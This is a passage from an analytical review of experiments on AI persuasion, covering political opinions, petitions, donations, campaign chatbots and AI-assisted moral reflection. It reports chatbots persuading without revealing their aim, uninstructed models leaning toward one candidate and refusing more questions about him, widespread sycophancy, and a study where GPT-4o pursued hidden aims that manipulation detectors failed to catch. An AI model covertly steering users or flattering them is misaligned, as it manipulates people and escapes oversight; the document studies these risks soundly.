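Fine-tuning may have failed because some conversations succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model says. Some participants are easily persuaded, and others mark the scale carelessly, so a model that imitates the conversations with the largest changes is partly copying ones that succeeded by chance. The reward model was trained on the same noisy data, but it had to learn what distinguished more successful conversations from less successful ones. It also led the Llama models to make about one more claim per conversation, with slightly lower accuracy. At the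 earlier average of 0.30 points per claim, the extra claim would explain only a small part of the 2.32 points.

With commercial models, the reward model helped much less. It made no detectable difference in the second study and added 0.80 points in the third, for an average of 0.63 on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from. A simple formula shows why that would matter. If the persuasiveness of the possible replies follows a bell curve, choosing the best-looking of $k$ replies improves the average reply by

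$$\text{gain} = r \times \sigma \times m_k$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the replies' persuasiveness, $r$ is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the replies' actual persuasiveness, and $m_k$ is how many standard deviations the best of $k$ random draws lies above the average. $m_k$ is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20, so writing 20 replies instead of 12 raises the gain by only 15%, whereas halving $\sigma$ halves the gain.

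The method could probably do better than it did here. All the replies at a given turn followed the same strategy, so the reward model could not switch from storytelling to facts when facts would have worked better.

### A small model that caught up, and two versions of GPT-4o

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the effect of the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computation to train. Based on the trend for models with identical post-training, a 3-point gain without the reward model would require about 44 times the computation ($10^{3/1.83} \approx 44$).

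The experiment only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The persuading model was small, but a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, chose its replies. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations in which participants had rated their opinions before and after. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial models entirely would have to train an open model to choose the replies, and it might choose less well.

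The two versions of GPT-4o show how much ordinary post-training can matter. They are thought to be the same size, but the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version across all conditions of the third study, and 3.1 points more persuasive without the reward model. The 3.50-point difference is larger than the 3.19 points Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computation, and they expect future gains to come mainly from post-training.

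The two numbers are too close to rank with confidence, since the prediction alone could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.3 points. The 3.50-point difference also comes from only one pair of versions, and a typical update might change persuasiveness much less. Still, a company can update a model's post-training within months, while a hundredfold increase in computation would be extremely expensive. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the versions, so we can't tell from the experiment which part of the training made the newer version more persuasive.

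### Newer models

The models behind these trends were all at least 18 months old by October 2026, which is old for this field. Those in the message experiment date from spring 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the conversational comparison is the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

The British contest between humans and AI used more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, in experiments that ended in May 2026. The AI's average effect in the two debating experiments was 13.9 points, compared with 10.6 points for the earlier leading models. But the newer models were all instructed to rely on facts, and with similar instructions GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had already moved opinions by about 15 points. The comparison is loose because the issues differed, but there is no sign in it that a year of development made models more persuasive.

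Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best among their models. It differs from the others in developer and training as well as size, so its lead is weak evidence about whether size helps. The ranking also seems to depend on the task. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a theory more than Gemini 3 Pro did, but Gemini 3 Pro was better at lowering it.

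### Is there a ceiling?

The 2024 preprint predicted an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 points for single messages, but said models trained to persuade might exceed it. Conversations have since exceeded 12 points, but the prediction covered only single messages. In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4.5's message was only 0.8 points more persuasive than GPT-4o's, which is consistent with larger models gaining little when limited to 200 words.

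A limit on what a bigger model can do with one paragraph is different from a limit on how far people can be persuaded. To support the idea of a limit on how far people can be persuaded, Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication, including work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are less gullible than is often thought. On this view, listeners compare new claims with what they already believe and consider how far to trust the speaker. That makes some limit plausible, but we can't tell from it whether an average conversation could move people by 15 points or by 40, and the experiments did not measure such a limit.

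Two results could mean that persuasiveness is nearing a limit, but both have other possible explanations. The reward model helped the weaker open models more than the stronger commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were more uniform. The best combinations of model and instructions cluster around 15 points, but most of them use fact-based conversations of about ten minutes, so they may be reaching the limit of only that kind of conversation.

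The effect of the instruction to use facts suggests that the leading models were not close to a ceiling. GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained roughly two to three times as much from it as the less persuasive August 2024 version, but the most persuasive models should have gained least if they had been near a ceiling. Any ceiling for these conversations must therefore be well above 10 points. Among people who initially disagreed, the best combinations shifted attitudes by about 26 points, so the overall average of about 15 is not a limit for everyone.

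## Do the effects carry over to behaviour and to ordinary use of AI?

Almost all the results so far come from survey questions that paid participants answered after a chatbot had argued with them on researchers' instructions. In ordinary use, people aren't paid to discuss political issues with a chatbot, and the chatbot usually hasn't been told to change their minds. Campaigns also care less about people's opinions than about whether they vote, sign petitions or give money.

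### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person was randomly assigned a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or one for protecting trees. Some then talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign it without revealing that aim, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Signing took some effort because participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

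The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 percentage points in the second, in March 2026. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus.

These effects are large compared with the change in attitudes. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, or about 4 points out of 100 by the earlier rough conversion. Some of the extra signatures may have come from spending seven minutes on the cause while the control group thought about something else. A leaflet might have had some of the same effect, but neither experiment included a group that read one.

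### Why attitudes did not predict actions

The researchers also checked whether larger changes in attitude went with more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second.

These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With so few conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Random error in the individual estimates also pulls a correlation towards zero.

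The results for fact-heavy instructions are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to present facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the same approach was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). The best for getting signatures was a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies (23.7 points), followed by one that helped people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points).

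The extra signatures came mainly from participants who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mainly among those who did not. Someone who has opposed facial recognition for years has little opinion left to change, but may never have signed a petition about it. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes had stayed the same only because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

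The earlier finding that facts persuade best may therefore be a poor guide for a campaign that wants its supporters to act. It is also unclear how far the petition results extend to actions that take more effort, because signing is free and takes only a minute.

### Giving money

The professional canvassers who changed attitudes less than the AI did came from a British fundraising firm, and Hackenburg and colleagues also tested canvassers from that firm on fundraising. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. In the experiment, 2,888 people talked with one of 18 canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

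Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The paper describes Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

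The stakes were low because participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just earned. The firm's real donors had given about £36.50 each on average.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0). This rules out the possibility that most of Claude's original lead lasted. But if 14% of it had lasted, as 14% of the AI's effect on policy attitudes did, the remaining 2 pence would have been too small to detect.

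However, a fading effect matters less for donations than for opinions, because a charity keeps the money even if the donor has lost interest by the following week. The effect only needs to last until the end of the conversation if the persuader can ask for the donation then.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

An ordinary chatbot may still influence people if its answers lean to one side. Potter, Lai and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), while Joe Biden was the presumptive Democratic candidate for president. They recruited 935 registered American voters, 695 of whom had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo about Biden's and Trump's policies. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

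When asked to vote 100 times each, 16 of 18 models chose Biden every time. The models also refused 36% of questions about the negative effects of his policies, compared with 17% for Trump's. After participants talked with the models, Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. About a quarter of those who were initially neutral came to favour him, while his existing supporters did not change significantly.

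The growth in Biden's lead is a before-and-after comparison, which can't by itself rule out that opinions changed for other reasons, and these models are now more than two years old. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about policies. In its preregistered experiment, voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 points towards the model's position on average. But this shift came from the conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, which moved people over 10 points further than conversations without such instructions. When the model had no such instructions, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had declared meaningful in advance.

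The topics of the conversations may explain the difference. Potter and colleagues' models leaned heavily towards one of two candidates. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on some issues and to the right of committed Republicans on others. But a model that takes a position when researchers make it choose may barely express that position when a user asks about the issue, which would leave little to persuade the user.

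A study of spoken conversations provides some evidence that AI can influence people without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The control group recorded their own views instead, so the comparison removes the effect of thinking the question through.

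| What researchers told GPT-4o | Shift compared with control (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| No position to take | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

Even when it wasn't arguing for a position, GPT-4o shifted people's attitudes by the equivalent of almost 4 points out of 100. But the study covered only one model and one topic, feminism, and some participants may have given the answer that seemed more respectable after discussing the topic aloud.

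The other two rows show what happens when a model is told to hold a view but not to persuade anyone of it. GPT-4o had a much larger effect when the view matched the direction in which it already leaned. It used evidence in 98% of conversations when defending "not far enough" and in 88% when defending "too far". Among users who disagreed with it, it addressed the reasons of 83% when defending "not far enough" but only 25% when defending "too far". Frantzi and colleagues suspect that its training made one side easier for it to argue, but acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for the other side.

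Other experiments found that a chatbot with a built-in slant can influence people. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) describes a study in which biased versions of ChatGPT often swayed people by reframing the topic. According to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, the study's 299 participants included Republicans and Democrats, and some of the issues were obscure, such as covenant marriage. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that were not openly partisan. Its 336 participants decided whether to change US defence spending, and chatbots that framed the decision around particular values changed people's choices compared with a neutral chatbot.

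AI can influence opinions without a conversation or false claims. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that reading AI-written summaries of historical events shifted people's opinions slightly, even when the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. Nobody had designed these summaries to change minds, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). Frantzi and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants, which suggest text as a person types, changed users' attitudes without their noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, and Potter and colleagues' paper, as evidence that everyday exchanges with chatbots can shift political views.

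An uninstructed chatbot seems to be able to move opinions by a few points when its answers lean clearly to one side. Aldahoul and colleagues' result suggests that on many policy questions the answers don't lean enough to matter, at least in one conversation.

### Persuasive techniques are not persuasion

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested five models in 6,000 simulated conversations that began with questions from Reddit, with another model playing the user. When the models had no instruction to persuade, an automated check found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human answers to the same Reddit posts. Because the users were simulated, these figures don't show how often chatbots persuade people.

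The most common technique was the "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the models' replies. This definition of persuasion is broad enough to include a chatbot recommending a dentist and explaining why. The study had no human users, so it could measure how the models write but not whether anyone changed their mind.

Counting manipulative techniques may be a poor way to predict how far a conversation changes people's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on AI. The results of four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A filter that blocks manipulative-sounding replies could therefore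 miss the conversations that influence people most.

### Taking a stance or agreeing with the user

Chatbots also tend to flatter people and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. This might push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, whereas a chatbot with a fixed left-wing leaning should move everyone to the left.

An average can hide the second kind of influence. Suppose half the participants start at 30 and move to 25, while the other half start at 70 and move to 75. The average stays at 50, but the gap between the halves grows from 40 points to 50. Aldahoul and colleagues found that uninstructed models did not pull people towards the models' own positions, but the models could still have changed people's views.

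In the voice study, an automated check classified 98% of GPT-4o's conversations as sycophantic when the model had no position to defend, and 87% when it did. Sycophancy was not associated with a change of opinion, but people found sycophantic conversations more convincing and closer to their own views.

The lack of an association is weak evidence that flattery is harmless. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so the comparison group was small. The margin of error was about half a point on the 10-point scale, which is larger than the effect of the uninstructed chatbot.

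*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this more directly in an experiment with 1,968 people. GPT-4 weakened people's political attitudes but did not strengthen them. This counts against the idea that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot makes people more extreme. Here too, people may already have known the arguments for their own side. Months of agreement from an assistant someone uses every day could still have an effect that a short experiment would miss.

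### Who actually talks to a campaign's chatbot?

Political campaigns have begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Deseret News (2026) describes Convos, a company whose chatbots draw only on material such as a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used one to contact voters. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the chatbot targeted voters listed as undecided, introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record.

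KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the campaign texted more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one conversation for every hundred voters. Another company, Vector Political, reported a similar rate in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. The company says 5% to 10% of people reply and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to 0.5% to 2% of all recipients.

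Taylor won by a large margin, but that doesn't show that the chatbot helped. A rough calculation suggests how much it could have done:

$$\text{votes gained} = \text{people texted} \times \text{share who talk} \times \text{effect on vote choice}$$

If each conversation raised the chance of voting for Taylor by 10 percentage points, Taylor would gain 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1,000 votes. Ten points is about the largest difference between opposing AIs in the Canadian and Polish election experiments. With the 3-point difference found for Harris, the gain would be about 300 votes. Both are high estimates because they assume the effect lasts until people vote.

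The calculation leaves out two possible benefits of the chatbot. The text may remind people to vote even if they never reply. People who do reply may already support the candidate, and if so, the petition results suggest that a conversation could get more of them to act. A campaign could measure both effects by texting a random half of its list and comparing turnout between the halves, but the reports on Wisconsin mention no such test.

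General-purpose chatbots reach far more people than campaign chatbots do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with the general-purpose ones each week, including about politics. But these users choose the topic, often want a quick answer, and mostly talk with a model that nobody has told to persuade them. In the experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade, as a campaign would, and paid participants to stay for several minutes.

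Experiments outside paid surveys would help, but they raise ethical problems when people haven't agreed to take part. In 2025, researchers tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without authorization. The experiment was closer to ordinary life than a survey, but its disputed status makes it a poor basis for any estimate.

### Opposing messages and repeated conversations

In a real campaign, people also hear from the other side. If two equally persuasive chatbots argued opposing sides to the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, a corrective chatbot largely cancelled the earlier effect within minutes, though under unusually favourable conditions. But if each chatbot mainly reached its own side's supporters, the effects would not cancel out, and both sides might become more active. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that the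 companies behind the models could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Repeated conversations could matter more than any single one. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults. Each participant talked with one model about one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion.

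This dataset is useful for studying how people's reactions develop, but it can't show whether persuasion builds up. It has no control group. It also relies on people's own reports of how much they changed, and Krügel and colleagues found that people underestimate a chatbot's influence on them. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those who disliked the conversations were probably more likely to leave. The conversations were also unusual, because the researchers had the model point out fallacies in each person's arguments and encouraged participants to challenge it.

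The follow-ups of single conversations give a rough idea of what repetition might do. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, and each adds 9 points. If 40% of every effect survives each month, the total right after a conversation approaches

$$9 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots) = \frac{9}{1 - 0.4} = 15 \text{ points}$$

But the British follow-ups suggested that the effect drops steeply at first and then fades slowly. If 40% survives the first month and 90% of the remainder survives each month after that, the total after twelve conversations is

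$$9 \times \left[1 + 0.4 \times (1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{10})\right] \approx 34 \text{ points}$$

Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation adds as much as the first. That is unlikely because the person will have heard the best arguments by then, so even 15 points may be too high. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one, four or twelve conversations on the same issue and surveying everyone several months after the last one.

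## What do the findings imply for moral reflection assisted by AI across a whole civilization?

People who consult the same assistant for years may bring it moral questions as well as political ones. Some philosophers expect AI to also advise humanity as a whole during the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is worth valuing before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

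The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized the idea of a long reflection. According to the blog post *What is existential security*, Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes three phases. Humanity first lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy its potential, and keeps that risk low. It then reflects, and only afterwards acts on its conclusions. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists estimates of how long the reflection should last, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

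By 2026, some people in the field thought that months of reflection might be enough. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Stefan Torges traces this change to the expectation that AI could compress a century of intellectual progress into a decade, and perhaps compress reflection too.

Torges accepts this for "learning", by which he means coming to more accurate beliefs, but not for "becoming", which means changing what one values. Suppose an AI simulates a wiser version of someone and reports that the wiser version would give up their desire for revenge. The real person still has the desire after hearing this. On Torges's view, they still have to live through whatever would change them, and that takes about as long as it always did.

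Others expect people to leave more of their moral reflection to AI. In a 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill describes AI systems that are people's closest confidants, advise them on how to vote and guide them through ethical dilemmas. He expects people to trust these advisers more and more, while a handful of companies decide how the advisers use their discretion. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral arguments, once those systems are aligned and well tested.

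Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could reach the long reflection, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future. Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson also object that removing nearly all existential risk would require irreversible decisions, for example about global governance, that people were supposed to reflect on first. The choice of AI advisers seems to raise the same problem, because companies are already deciding how their models discuss moral questions before any long reflection on how they should.

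### How much of the worry rests on measurements?

The worry is that AI advisers would steer people's moral reflection towards conclusions they would not otherwise have reached. The experiments support some steps in the argument for this worry much better than others.

| Step | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|
| A model can move people towards either side of a question | Measured for policies, conspiracy theories and moral dilemmas |
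| People rarely notice false claims during a conversation | Measured for policies |
| A model can shift opinions without instructions to persuade | Measured on some topics, not detected on others |
| A model's leaning pushes its many users in the same direction | Partly measured: models give consistent answers, but their effect on a population is inferred |
| Small pushes add up over years | Inferred |
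| The pushes change basic values, not just answers | Inferred |

An AI's ability to move people either way matters more for reflection than for an election, because a campaign's aim is only to win, while reflection is supposed to reveal what people would value if they thought carefully. Lyu and colleagues used two versions of the same model to move some participants towards duties and others towards consequences. Participants in either group could have felt that they had thought the dilemmas through. If both conversations count as reflection, the outcome depended on which version the person talked with as well as on the person.

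Torges makes a related argument about predictions. Suppose someone would grow cynical if an AI predicted that they would, and generous if it predicted that instead. Either prediction would come true, so an AI that picks one is choosing for the person. Torges presents this as a logical possibility. The experiment with the two versions is a mild real example, though it covers only 20 dilemmas and two weeks.

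### Why a shared push does not average out

Large groups can be wise even when their members often make mistakes, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. They don't cancel if everyone makes the same one. Suppose that each person's answer on a 0–100 scale equals their considered view plus a push $b$ from an AI that everybody uses and a personal error $e_i$. The error in the average of $n$ people is then

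$$\text{error in the average} = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the personal errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, their average over $n$ people has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{n}$. Here is what happens with a shared push of 2 points.

| People | Typical size of the averaged personal errors (points) | Shared push (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
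| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The push is no larger than the noise among 100 people, but a hundred times larger than the noise among a million. It could also decide a close vote. If people's views follow a bell curve centered on the midpoint with a standard deviation of 27 points, moving everyone 2 points in the same direction would turn a 50–50 split into about 53–47.

This is arithmetic, and the experiments only bear on whether its assumptions are realistic. The push can vary between people, since only its average affects the result, but it has to point in a consistent direction. Potter and colleagues' voting tests suggest that a model's leaning can be very consistent. But an agreeable model might push its left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions, which would hardly move the average.

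Lyu and colleagues raise the same concern about moral views. They argue that modest shifts in many individuals could add up to changes in public attitudes on questions such as how to allocate healthcare, but their experiments measured only the individual shifts.

Schools, churches and newspapers have always pushed many people in the same direction, but AI influence may come from far fewer sources. A world that relies on four or five models might lack the disagreement found among 500 newspapers in one country. People would also be less likely to correct an error through discussion if they had all picked it up from the same model.

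### How small pushes could add up

Whether a small push matters also depends on how often people receive it and how quickly it fades. The earlier calculation for monthly conversations can be generalized to any number of points $d$ that each conversation adds and any share $r$ of the accumulated change that survives until the next one. If $x_n$ is the total change right after conversation number $n$, then

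$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n + d$$

The total stops growing when each conversation adds exactly as much as fades in between. Setting $x_{n+1} = x_n = x$ gives

$$x = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

Suppose an ordinary chatbot moves its users by half a point each time they discuss a question, an effect too small for most of the experiments to detect. If users have these conversations weekly and 40% of the change survives each month, the fraction surviving each week, $r$, is about 0.81. The total shift then approaches 0.5/0.19, or about 2.6 points, and reaches 90% of that in 11 weeks.

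The assumption that every conversation adds the same amount is again the least plausible part, especially since a model that leans slightly one way has no reason to push anyone to the far end of the scale. A more realistic version lets each conversation close a fixed share $k$ of the distance between the person's current view and the model's. If they start $G$ points apart, the total change approaches

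$$x = \frac{kG}{1 - r(1-k)}$$

This can never exceed $G$. The table uses a starting distance of 20 points, a first push of half a point ($k = 0.025$), and the two survival rates considered earlier for the British follow-ups. Neither rate fits all of those results, so both are rough illustrations.

| Conversations | Share surviving each month | Total if every push is equal (points) | Total if pushes shrink near the model's view (points) |
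|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 40% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Weekly | 83% | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| Daily | 40% | 16.8 | 9.3 |
| Daily | 83% | 81.9 | 16.2 |

The 81.9 points in the bottom row are absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the version with equal pushes. But even in the version with shrinking pushes, repeated pushes that start at half a point could eventually move someone most of the way to the model's view.

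Several things would make both versions inaccurate. Few people discuss the same moral question every week, let alone every day. Friends, news and events work against the assistant's influence between conversations. Someone who notices that the assistant always leans one way may start to discount what it writes, and the company may change that leaning in its next update. The survival rates also come from single conversations in which a model openly argued for a position, and nobody knows whether the effect of a gentle, repeated nudge fades faster or more slowly. I would therefore not use the table to predict anything, but it does show that years of use can have a large effect even when an experiment with one conversation finds almost none.

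### When conversations resemble deliberation

AI influence can be good for people. Someone who changes their mind because an AI explained a tax they had misunderstood is probably better off. But it is hard to distinguish this kind of influence from manipulation without first agreeing on which opinions are right.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls as the standard. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, before answering the same questions again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people of all parties can accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind, even if they disagree about where opinion should end up.

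Their experiment had 4,088 American participants and used 65 proposals from four such polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy. Three-quarters of participants discussed one topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, and encouraged participants to use the chatbot as a discussion partner to explore their own views. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

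The proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The relationship was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it was absent among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0–10 scale, the average participant's answers moved by 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 for the chatbot proposals. These figures include movement in either direction and changes due to careless answering, so they are not comparable to the persuasive effects in earlier experiments.

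However, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The gap between them was practically unchanged (+0.03 points), whereas it shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

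### Is a deliberative poll the right standard?

I think that if a model moves people's views in the opposite direction from a careful public discussion, such as a deliberative poll, somebody should find out why. Movement in the same direction is only weak evidence that the model's influence is good, because much could still be wrong.

A correlation across proposals does not detect a push that is the same for all of them, such as a constant push towards saying yes. Suppose a poll changes support for four proposals by +8, +4, 0 and −4 points, and an AI changes it by +10, +8, +6 and +4. The correlation is perfect, even though the AI raised support for the last proposal and the poll lowered it. It is therefore important to look at individual proposals as well, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend for large differences.

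Similar shifts in opinion can also come from different processes. In a deliberative poll, people hear from opponents and can question experts who disagree. A chatbot could produce a similar average shift with a one-sided list of facts that happened to favour the side the poll's participants came to prefer. Both might simply be moving people towards what experts think, since the models have probably learned from the same kind of material that goes into briefing papers. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

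Using deliberative polls as the standard has limits. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The polls also go out of date quickly, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI might raise a good consideration that the citizens and their experts missed, and its influence would then look bad by this standard. The polls were also all American and mostly about policy details. Questions such as whether future people matter as much as present ones would be more relevant to a long reflection, but no deliberative poll on that question has enough authority to serve as the standard.

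### Helping people to doubt and to agree

AI might also help without arguing for any conclusion, by improving how people think. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two conversations with GPT-4.1. In the 12-minute humility conversation, the model discussed what intellectual humility means, had people apply it to scenarios, and then asked them for examples of their own. The control group talked about healthcare, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

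On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, humility rose by 0.26 points in the first group and 0.07 in the control group. The difference of 0.19 points, equivalent to about 3 points on a 0–100 scale, was the same two weeks later. The effect doesn't seem to have faded, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could have shrunk by about half.

The main weakness is that people rated themselves. The model had instructions to teach openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. People then reported whether they agreed with statements such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". Someone who had just spent 12 minutes on why that is good would know the right answer. A better test would give people evidence against one of their beliefs and measure whether they revise that belief more than the control group does.

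Even a real increase in humility might not protect people from a biased adviser. A person who takes seriously that they may be wrong will listen to good objections, but may also give in more easily to a chatbot that sounds confident. An experiment could test this by having a second model argue for false claims after the humility conversation.

AI can also work with a group instead of advising its members separately. The "Habermas Machine" of 2024, an early example, drafted statements that people with different opinions might jointly accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which Hewitt and colleagues cite. This role leaves the arguing to people. But drafting a statement means choosing which disagreements to mention and which to play down, so the worry about a shared leaning also applies to the drafts.

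### From ten-minute chats to a civilization's values

The experiments differ from a long reflection in at least four ways, and these differences don't all point in the same direction.

A false claim that persuades people in a nine-minute conversation might not survive years of criticism, which is a reason for optimism if the reflection is long, but much less so if people expect to finish in months. Every participant in these experiments was also old enough to have formed some opinions without AI, and much of the fading in attitude change was presumably due to people returning to those opinions. Children who grow up with an AI adviser may have no earlier view to return to.

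Participants also answered alone. A civilization has universities, courts, newspapers and parliaments, where people are paid to find mistakes in one another's arguments. They could catch errors that a person answering alone would miss. These institutions would be less useful if their members all consulted the same few models before they met.

Policy opinions are probably also easier to move than basic values, because AI conversations moved views of Trump and Harris in the American presidential experiment much less than they moved views on psychedelics. The evidence on moral judgements doesn't settle whether basic values are harder to move, because people may have changed their answers to dilemmas without changing any principle. Torges would say that an answer alone doesn't count as becoming, which makes it a poor sign of progress. If people adopt an AI's moral verdicts after a few months,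 as Landes and colleagues' participants partly did within minutes and without being given reasons, a survey could record a new consensus even though hardly anyone had reflected.

Finally, the changes in opinion in the experiments faded after one conversation, but the advisers MacAskill describes would always be available. Fading also depends on what people hear afterwards, and the participants went back to a world in which most arguments came from other people. If AI systems come to write much of the news and advise people's friends too, there will be less to move opinions back to where they started.

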